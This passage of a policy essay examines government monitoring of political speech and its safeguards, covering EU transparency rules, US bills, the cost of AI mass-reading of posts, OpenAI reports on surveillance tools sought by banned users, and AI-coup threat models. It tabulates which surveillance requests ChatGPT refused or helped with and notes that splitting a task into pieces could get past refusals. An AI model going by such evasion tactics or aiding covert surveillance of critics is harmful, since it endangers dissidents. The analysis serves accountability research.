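Prior review takes time, and a covert network can post thousands of copies while lawyers are still drafting. One compromise would be an emergency order that lapses after two days unless a judge confirms it.

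Reviewing government action afterward has a better record, at least when the government acts openly. Two American judges ruled against the policy on foreign students, and India's Supreme Court got an opposition party's pages restored. But review failed in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where the plaintiffs could not link officials' messages to what happened to their posts, and the challenges to Sahyog are on hold. Because this review comes later, it hardly slows the response to a covert campaign, but the ruling may come after the election.

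Later review often depends on whether the person affected is notified. When Google told a man that the Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed his account information, he went to court and the department withdrew the subpoena. Britain's unit gave no comparable notice to the people whose posts it flagged.

Officials object that notice warns covert operators. That is a good reason to delay notice while investigators are still watching a network, but a poor one after a platform has removed the accounts, because the operators can see that the accounts are gone.

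### Limits on who may watch and who decides

Viginum is limited to foreign actors, which keeps genuine French voters outside its remit, whereas Britain's unit had no such limit and its files came to include many British critics. But the limit also excludes covert domestic campaigns. Viginum could not have pursued a French equivalent of the Honduran president's fake supporters, and a similar limit in Romania would have excluded the best-documented payments, which came from a Romanian. Nor does such a limit protect foreigners who live in the country, such as the students arrested in the United States.

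Canada's panel is the closest to an independent board with real power, although the Prime Minister appoints its members. Officials disclosed an operation against an opposition candidate in 2025, which is a good sign, but the panel has not yet faced a Prime Minister determined to manipulate it. France's ethics committee can only advise. A board can also be too cautious during a campaign, as the response to false stories about Kenny Chiu in 2021 suggests.

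None of the countries gave opposition parties a vote on what to watch or publish. Canada's classified briefings came closest, but in Don Valley North they left the governing party to judge its own candidate. Wider access increases the risk of leaks, and a party that benefits from a covert campaign might warn the people running it.

### Records, expiry dates and refusal

Records that outsiders could see were useful even to critics of the people who kept them. Anyone arguing about the Election Integrity Partnership can use its published figures on what platforms did with its reports. In Britain, where ministers refused to give a total, people are still arguing about how large the programme was. Opening records to outsiders during a live covert campaign does little harm if the records leave out detection methods.

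Few monitoring powers have expiry dates. Britain's temporary team became permanent, and the clearest deadline in the American cases applies to a safeguard, the Missouri consent decree, which lapses after ten years. Canada's protocol applies only during election campaigns, which keeps the panel out of ordinary politics. But a power that has lapsed may be unavailable when a covert campaign starts early, so having parliament vote on renewal by a fixed date would be safer than letting the power end suddenly.

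A platform's right to refuse held up well where refusal had no legal penalty. Platforms took no visible action on about two-thirds of the links in the Partnership's reports, and Reddit resisted demands for the names of ICE's critics. In India, platforms formally have this right but mostly can't use it in practice, as Meta's handling of the Congress party's videos showed. The right also lets a company reject an accurate report about a fake network as easily as an abusive report, and it doesn't protect people when agents go directly to their homes.

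### How the Digital Services Act gives notice

The European Union's Digital Services Act combines several of these safeguards. When a platform restricts a post, it must normally send the user a statement of reasons explaining which law or rule the post broke, whether software was involved and how to appeal. According to the European Commission, a public database has collected anonymised copies of these statements since September 2023.

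Under this law, Ana, the opposition volunteer, would learn on Thursday night why the platform had removed her post and whether it had acted on someone's report. The platform has to name the person or body that sent the report only where strictly necessary, so if the housing ministry had reported her, she might never know.

She could then complain to the platform, go to court or take the dispute to a certified outside body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. This shows that appeals are more than a formality, but it doesn't mean that half of all removals are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to complain.

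Official orders have stricter rules, which a Sahyog notice would not meet. An order to act against illegal content must cite its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal, identify the authority and the exact content, and say how the platform and the user can challenge the order. The platform must tell the authority what it did and inform the user. The power to issue the order must come from another law.

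Providers generally comply with European orders. Latvia's regulator, PTAC, learned of 497 orders in 2025, and platforms and other providers had fully carried out 495 of them. Online gambling accounted for 330 orders and electronic mass media for 130, but these totals don't show how many of the media orders concerned politics. The public database doesn't show this either, because platforms don't have to file a statement of reasons for official orders and report them only as totals.

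### What the records contain

An audit suggests that the database is a good idea but contains poor data. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630 million statements that eight large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. It compares them with the platforms' own summary reports, which should describe the same actions.

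The summary reports and the database often did not match. X reported 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, but filed no statements about them. The summary reports list 3,487 actions that followed notices from trusted flaggers, the approved bodies whose notices get priority, while the database has 1,571. YouTube reported 84 such actions and filed a statement for only one.

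Decisions also appeared in the database late, with a median delay of 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. A journalist investigating removals in the last two weeks of a campaign could therefore find much of the evidence missing until after the vote.

X also marked almost all its statements as free of automation, even though it reported acting on nearly every post the day it was created. Trujillo and colleagues call that implausible. Such errors make it harder to audit for political bias, because an auditor needs to know whether a person or a program made the decision. Even if the records were perfect, the statements can't be matched to particular posts or users, so an outsider can count removals for "illegal speech" but can't tell whether they fell more heavily on one party.

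### Researchers still waiting for data

The law also lets researchers request a platform's internal data to answer that question, if they are studying a serious risk to society, such as a threat to elections. They must belong to a research institution, protect the data and publish their results free of charge, according to a guide from the European Commission (2025). A regulator, not the platform, decides whether they qualify.

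Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 election on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Their request included reports about content and the company's internal guidelines. They and a colleague wanted to study how paid influencers and livestreams had promoted candidates. Romania's court did not have this kind of evidence. In February 2026 the Irish regulator responsible for TikTok rejected the request on five of seven grounds.

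Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, blame themselves for part of this. They failed to prove that they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority, and they gave too little detail on security and on why they needed the data. They accept that such sensitive material requires strict safeguards, but warn that researchers will need lawyers and security staff to apply. A small university or local newspaper is unlikely to manage that during an election dispute.

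Researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 without obtaining any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September regulators had still approved none, according to conference notes by Bruns (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). This safeguard had therefore produced no independent checks almost a year after the portal opened.

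### Can trusted flaggers be captured?

By 6 November 2026, national regulators had approved 90 trusted flaggers in 22 countries, mostly groups such as child protection hotlines, consumer organisations and anti-piracy firms. Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer group. They are supposed to report illegal content, and most false political claims are legal. This makes it hard to defend German critics' description of the system as an "opinion police", which heise's *Digital Services Act* reports.

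Many of them also lack the resources to police anyone's opinions. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed people from seven of these organisations. One had spent more than 200 working hours applying for the status, and the status brought more work without more money. If only well-funded bodies can afford the role, governments will have an advantage over volunteers.

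The European Commission's list, *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, gives "negative effects on civic discourse and elections" as an area of expertise for several flaggers. The Act requires flaggers to be independent of platforms, but it doesn't expressly require independence from governments. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* warns that a state body can use a priority notice to get much the same result as an official order without the order's safeguards.

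The European Commission recognised part of this problem in draft guidelines in May 2026. It said that an authority with the power to order removals should not also be a trusted flagger, because platforms might be unable to tell which role it was acting in. Then, on 27 October, the Commission proposed a monitoring centre inside Frontex, the EU's border agency, which would seek trusted flagger status. *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals or demand information about users.

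The Commission's reason is that smugglers use social media to organise illegal crossings. In its defence, it says that Frontex would only ask for orders and national authorities would issue them. This is a real legal difference, but a platform that rejects a Frontex notice would still know that Frontex could ask a national authority for an order about the same post. EFF and ARTICLE 19 (2026), two free expression groups, had warned in July that platforms might treat police notices as removal orders in practice.

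Jahangir reports that the centre's proposed subjects include not only smuggling but also disinformation and the "instrumentalization of migration". Migration decides elections in several European countries, so an opposition party's posts about the border could easily end up in the same searches. The proposal is not law, and 28 rights organisations have asked the Commission to withdraw it. Still, it shows how a system built mostly around hotlines and consumer groups could come to include a government agency with a stake in a political argument.

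The Global Network Initiative suggests excluding law enforcement bodies from trusted flagger status and telling users when a government body sent the notice. It also wants government-linked flaggers to reapply every two years, since the status otherwise has no end date. Ireland already grants the status for three years at a time, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*.

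Even with these reforms, an agency that fails to get official status could still try a voluntary flagging scheme. A study for the Commission found 47 of these alongside the official scheme, four of them run by governmental organisations (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*).

### What American lawmakers propose

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, and each of the main proposals from 2026 addresses only part of the problem. The JAWBONE Act, which Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in June, covers government pressure on private companies. It would let people sue when officials illegally coerce a company into censoring them and make government requests more transparent, according to *Wyden, Cruz Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, from Wyden's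 office.

Agencies would have to log their communications with platforms and send them to a public portal every 120 days, and Congress would get an unredacted version, according to a summary by the software company Mysterium VPN. The log could supply the link that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not prove. But 120 days is longer than many election campaigns, so a candidate might not learn of a request until after the vote.

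Of the bill's sponsors, Cruz cites the Biden administration's use of CISA and Wyden cites Trump's threats to cable companies over late-night comedy, so both parties have a reason to support it. The bill leaves officials free to persuade, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* supports drawing the line there. EFF welcomed the bill and argues that companies must also stay free to moderate as they wish, since otherwise the government could dictate what they carry.

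The JAWBONE Act would not have helped David Streever, because ICE sent agents to his house without asking a platform for anything. A House bill might cover some cases in which the government acts directly. *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), from Rep. Harriet Hageman's office, describes a right to sue federal employees who use AI to violate someone's First Amendment rights. To sue, a critic would still have to find out that AI was involved. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban the Defense Department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance, MeriTalk reports, but ICE is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

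*Stop the Chill* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the proposal that most closely addresses ICE's monitoring. It asks Congress to bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. The group points to misuse under both parties. In March 2021, under Biden, a Postal Service programme used AI tools to track right-leaning accounts' posts about protests.

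The police would lose little from such a ban, because tone ratings are a poor way to find threats. How well the ban worked would depend largely on its wording. ICE could argue that people who mention ICE are not a whole population, and a vendor could rename its hostility score a threat score. Officials could also still work from a list of names, which is how the reports on student protesters began.

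## What more capable AI changes for a government that wants to watch its critics

Staff numbers have always limited how many critics a government can watch. Britain's counter-disinformation unit had about 25 people from its lead department at the busiest point of the pandemic, and they could read only a tiny share of what the public posted. Language models can now do much of that reading, so a government can watch more people without hiring proportionally more staff.

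### Reading 100 million posts a day

Suppose people in Ana's country publish 100 million posts a day and the housing ministry wants to read them all. Someone who spends just under half a minute on each post can read 1,000 in an eight-hour day, so the ministry would need 100,000 readers. It could hardly afford that many people, and it couldn't keep them secret.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Assume that a post averages 100 tokens and that a small model costs $0.10 per million tokens, roughly what the cheapest commercial models charged in 2025:

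- Text to read: 100 million posts × 100 tokens = 10 billion tokens
- Cost of reading it: 10,000 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $1,000 a day

Even at $20 a day, the human readers would cost $2 million in wages. The model also has to read its instructions and write its answers, but if that made the job ten times as expensive, using the model would still cost only 0.5% as much as paying the readers.

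The results can still be inaccurate at this low price. Suppose 100,000 of the day's posts attack the ministry, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly marks 1% of the others. It would correctly mark 90,000 posts and wrongly mark 999,000, so only about 8% of the marked posts would actually attack the ministry. Checking all the marked posts by hand would take 1,089 people.

A more capable model could make a bigger difference at this second stage. It could reread each marked post with 1,000 tokens of the author's earlier posts, which would help it tell a joke from an attack. At $5 per million tokens, this would cost about $6,000 a day. If it cleared 95% of the false positives and kept all the correct marks, 140 people could check the remaining posts.

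These error rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out two other obstacles. First, the ministry has to obtain the posts. Platforms can restrict bulk collection, and the ministry can't read private group chats unless a member passes them on. Second, someone has to act on the results. Using AI to read messages would not have shortened ICE agents' trip to the home of David Streever, the author who had emailed the agency's head. Software can take down posts, however, as it already does in response to Indian orders to Meta.

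### What OpenAI's banned users were building

Some of the best public evidence that this work has begun comes from OpenAI, which publishes reports on some of the users it bans. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably run from China, whose users wrote sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to attend protests about human rights in China, and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities.

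A sales pitch is weak evidence of what a product does, and OpenAI could not verify the claims. The code that one user asked ChatGPT to debug is more informative. It most often specified a small version of Llama 3.1 to analyse the posts.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes two more plans. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. Another wanted help with a proposal to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The proposal, which did not define "high-risk", involved comparing transport bookings with police records.

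The most detailed case is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. One report claimed that 300 people in a single province were doing this work. Other reports described using AI for monitoring, profiling and translation, mostly with models the teams ran on their own equipment. The user named the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 among those they had tried.

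The operators also claimed to have used platforms' own rules against critics. They said they had provoked Hui Bo, a dissident, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted his account, but could not confirm why. If the claim is true, the police used the complaint system to target a critic without sending an official request that a platform could recognise and refuse.

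A more recent request came from accounts whose users wrote like people in China's public security system. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that they asked for an AI system to watch "key persons" on social media. The system would automatically collect "harmful" information about them, download videos for analysis and send risk alerts.

These reports show what some officials and contractors want, but they don't show how many such systems are running. The users mostly asked ChatGPT for designs, pitches and edits, and OpenAI found that they did not usually ask it to do the monitoring itself. OpenAI blocks access from China, so it sees only the users there who get around the block. The hundreds of operators in the 2026 case suggest that AI is still assisting a large workforce, not replacing it.

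### A leaked censorship dataset

A 2025 leak shows in more detail how a model can sort political speech. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) describes 133,000 pieces of content with prompts telling a model how to classify and rank sensitive material. The 38 categories ranged from sports and culture to politics. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* cites examples including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help with police who were extorting business owners.

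A list of banned words would probably miss both examples, because poverty and police are ordinary subjects. A language model can recognise that the writer is blaming officials. The leak therefore supports the idea that models let censors search for more kinds of speech, although nobody has established who made the dataset.

People still play a large part in Chinese censorship. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, AI makes a first pass and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. Political bias in the training data limits how well the models work, and studies that simulated filling gaps in the data found that this didn't make up for the bias. China's internet users also write in slang and coded language that outsiders struggle to follow, so the government cannot easily hire foreign workers to label examples.

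### What facial recognition did to unrest

None of this shows whether AI helps a government stay in control. The best attempt to measure that is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which studies facial recognition cameras in Chinese prefectures, the level of government below a province. It matches 9,267 local protests, demands and threats, drawn from a database of news reports for 2014 to 2020, with government contracts for facial recognition.

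They first found that unrest led the police and other security agencies to buy more, mostly in the following quarter. Where unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure usually varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations.

It was harder to find out whether the technology then reduced unrest, because the places that bought the most were the ones that already had trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this with the weather. People are more likely to protest in some conditions than others, and local police do not control a thunderstorm. The researchers used weather records to predict when unrest was likely, and checked whether such weather had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition. In their simplest version, with everything in standard deviations, the result was:

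effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × facial recognition already bought

The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average amount of the technology and 0.69, a quarter smaller, in one that is one standard deviation above the average. The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. This fits the idea that AI replaces some of the labour of control.

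The evidence is good but not conclusive. In two of the four versions of the calculation, the reduction met only the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. Police forces also chose how much to buy, so those that bought a lot may have differed in other ways. As a check, Beraja and colleagues looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no similar effect. They do not claim that China's stability is mainly due to AI.

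Facial recognition is only indirect evidence about monitoring speech. A camera's match to a person in a public square is either right or wrong, but classifying a post means interpreting what someone meant and applying a definition that an official wrote. The study also ends before language models were widely used. It measures unrest in a country where no opposition party can win power, whereas an incumbent elsewhere might frighten people out of protesting and still lose the election.

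### Fewer people who can refuse or leak

Cheaper labour matters for another reason, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order, work slowly or tell a journalist. If AI can do their jobs, a leader needs fewer of them, so fewer people have to find the leader's plans acceptable.

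The authors are mainly concerned with coups, including those by elected leaders who dismantle the limits on their own power. They warn about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, openly or secretly, and about a small group having sole access to the strongest systems. Watching critics is a much smaller project, but it also depends on people at every step:

| Step | Who can get in the way now | What AI could take over |
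|---|---|---|
| Collecting posts | An analyst who sees the search terms and leaks them | Writing and widening the searches |
| Sorting them | A reader who decides that a post is harmless | Applying the ministry's definition to every post |
| Linking accounts | An investigator who finds that the accounts belong to real volunteers | Comparing accounts and writing profiles |
| Deciding what to do | A senior colleague who rejects a recommendation | Ranking cases and drafting notices |
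| Acting | Platform staff, police officers, judges | Removing posts, but not visiting homes |

Several earlier cases support the argument. Sophie Zhang could give journalists Facebook's internal files because the company had employed a person to look for fake accounts. The hotel staff in New York refused to tell federal agents whether Streever had checked in. The most useful comparison is between YouTube, where staff still review India's takedown requests, and Meta, which has automated the work and reportedly removes more. Both companies receive requests from the same government and portal, though they may differ in other ways.

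But people were involved in every case of misuse too, and most of them did what they were asked. Contractors recorded British academics' opinions, and ICE's intelligence staff wrote reports on students named on a private website's list. A ministry with 140 willing employees doesn't need to replace them. Automation would help it most with work that many employees would find shameful or whose scale is hard to hide.

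Software can also leave a better record than people do. An official who dislikes the opposition may never write that down, but a model needs instructions, and a court or an auditor could read them. This helps only if the law requires the ministry to keep the instructions and show them to someone outside it.

### How strong the obstacles are

Courts and elections can still constrain a government that uses AI to monitor its critics. American judges ruled against the policy on foreign students, and Romania's governing parties lost the election that followed the annulment. But these checks depend on people finding out what the government is doing, and AI may reduce the number of employees who know about a secret list and could reveal it.

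Opponents can use AI too. Ana's party could have a model draft appeals for all thirty-one volunteers in an hour, or search public posts for fake accounts that support the ministry. This may help small parties more than large ones, because they have the fewest staff. But AI does not give them police records, travel data or the power to fine a platform, so which side gains more depends on what the ministry does. AI could help Ana's party contest a thousand takedowns, but the party can't contest a secret file if it doesn't know the file exists.

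Poor data also limits results, as the Chinese experience with slang suggests. A government may never get a complete and accurate list of its opponents, but it needs much less accuracy to make people careful, because a visit to the wrong critic still frightens the neighbours. Streever says he became more careful online after the agents' visit, though no search had found him.

That case also supports the most sceptical reply, that repression has worked without AI. Turkey did not need advanced software to jail a columnist. When a few dozen well-known people lead the opposition, any police force can track them without AI. AI adds more when opposition is spread among thousands of people like Ana, whom officials would not otherwise have time to read about.

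### What the models refused

A government that rents a model from a company needs the company's permission. OpenAI's rules forbid using its models for communications surveillance or for monitoring individuals without authorisation, and OpenAI applies this to governments that seek to suppress people's rights. Its reports also show what ChatGPT did when users asked for this kind of help:

| Request | Response |
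|---|---|
| Plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Refused |
| Write personal attacks on the dissident known as Teacher Li | Refused |
| Name the organisers of a petition in Mongolia | Gave only public information, which did not include the names |
| Design a system to watch "key persons" | Gave advice on storing data but not on collecting it |
| Debug code for a social media monitoring tool | Helped |
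| Edit status reports on operations against critics | Helped |

The model refused when the hostile purpose was plain and was more helpful when the task looked like office work. This is a problem for anyone relying on refusals, because most monitoring is office work. A request to sort posts by whether they attack the housing ministry looks much like a hotel chain's request to find its unhappy guests.

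The table is also a poor guide to how often models comply, because it contains only cases that OpenAI noticed and chose to publish. To measure this properly, researchers would need to give several models the same monitoring task, presented first as a request from a company checking its reputation and then as one from a ministry looking for opposition supporters, and publish how often each model helped. They should also try splitting the task into small pieces, as a careful official would.

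### What a refusal achieves

An AI model's refusal to help may not stop a campaign. ChatGPT refused to plan one against Takaichi, who later became prime minister of Japan, but the operators went ahead without its help. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign.

A government could use AI to watch its critics partly because of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model cannot see what users do with it or ban them. OpenAI gives away one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard. Open weights also have good uses, since a small newspaper or an opposition party can run the same model without asking a large company. But sorting posts doesn't require the best model, so a ministry that loses access to the best model may lose very little.

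Refusing still has some value because it can delay a project and makes officials look for people who can set up their own systems, which adds potential witnesses. If they use a weaker model, it may make more mistakes on the hardest tasks, such as interpreting coded jokes or compiling a profile from years of posts.

A company that runs the model can also see what its customers are doing. The public learned about the 300 operators because someone pasted their reports into ChatGPT. But officials learn from each published case to keep such material on their own machines, so this source of information may disappear.

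### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, came into conflict with its own government over limits on how Claude could be used. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the company would not let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human control. The department wanted permission for every lawful use.

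*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon collapsed and the department designated the company a supply chain risk, marking it as a danger to national security. The government also told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors they could not do even unrelated business with it.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* describes the designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism of the administration's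 position in the contract talks. Lin's final order permanently blocks the measures unless a higher court changes it.

The ruling protects a developer that refuses to let its AI be used for surveillance, much as the Supreme Court's decision in the National Rifle Association's case protects companies from officials' threats. It doesn't protect the public from the surveillance itself. Popular AI notes that the department may still switch from Claude to another supplier, so a developer's refusal prevents the surveillance only if the other suppliers refuse too.

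The department's phrase, "every lawful use", would allow a great deal of monitoring. The judges who ruled for foreign students in the United States left officials largely free to collect and sort public posts. A search for everyone who criticises an agency could therefore be lawful until the agency punishes someone.

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans also has gaps. It would not obviously cover a file on one critic or a search limited to foreign students. Under a contract like this, the company would probably be the first to decide how many people make surveillance "mass".

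### Who watches the developer

There is a serious argument for the department's position. Voters can remove a government and courts can review what it does, but nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that can forbid a use of AI that Congress allows has a kind of veto over public policy, and it could use that veto for worse reasons. It might refuse to help an opposition party it disliked, or quietly drop its limits in return for a large contract.

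Developers also run monitoring systems. OpenAI's investigators use AI tools to examine what users ask ChatGPT for and find people who misuse it. They then decide which accounts to ban and which cases to publish. The public cannot see the full conversations, so it has to trust OpenAI's description of them, just as it has to trust Meta when the company announces that it has removed a network of accounts.

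That trust is harder to give when the developer has a stake in the argument. OpenAI's June 2026 report, which described the plan to watch "key persons", was mainly about accounts, probably run from China, that criticised American policy on AI and tariffs. Some blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI depends on those data centres, and many Americans object to them for their own reasons.

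The company acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing public concerns and found that the posts had attracted little or no engagement. It was right to expose accounts posing as Americans, but the industry can use the report to suggest that opposition to data centres comes from Beijing, just as a minister could use a true report about foreign accounts against Ana's party.

Outsiders could check AI developers better if the developers published which government agencies use their models to analyse public speech, under what limits, and when those limits change. An independent tester could then try requests that those limits forbid on the version of the model the agencies use, which may differ from the public one. National security would justify hiding some of the details, but seldom the fact that a ministry had bought a tool to read posts by the country's own citizens.
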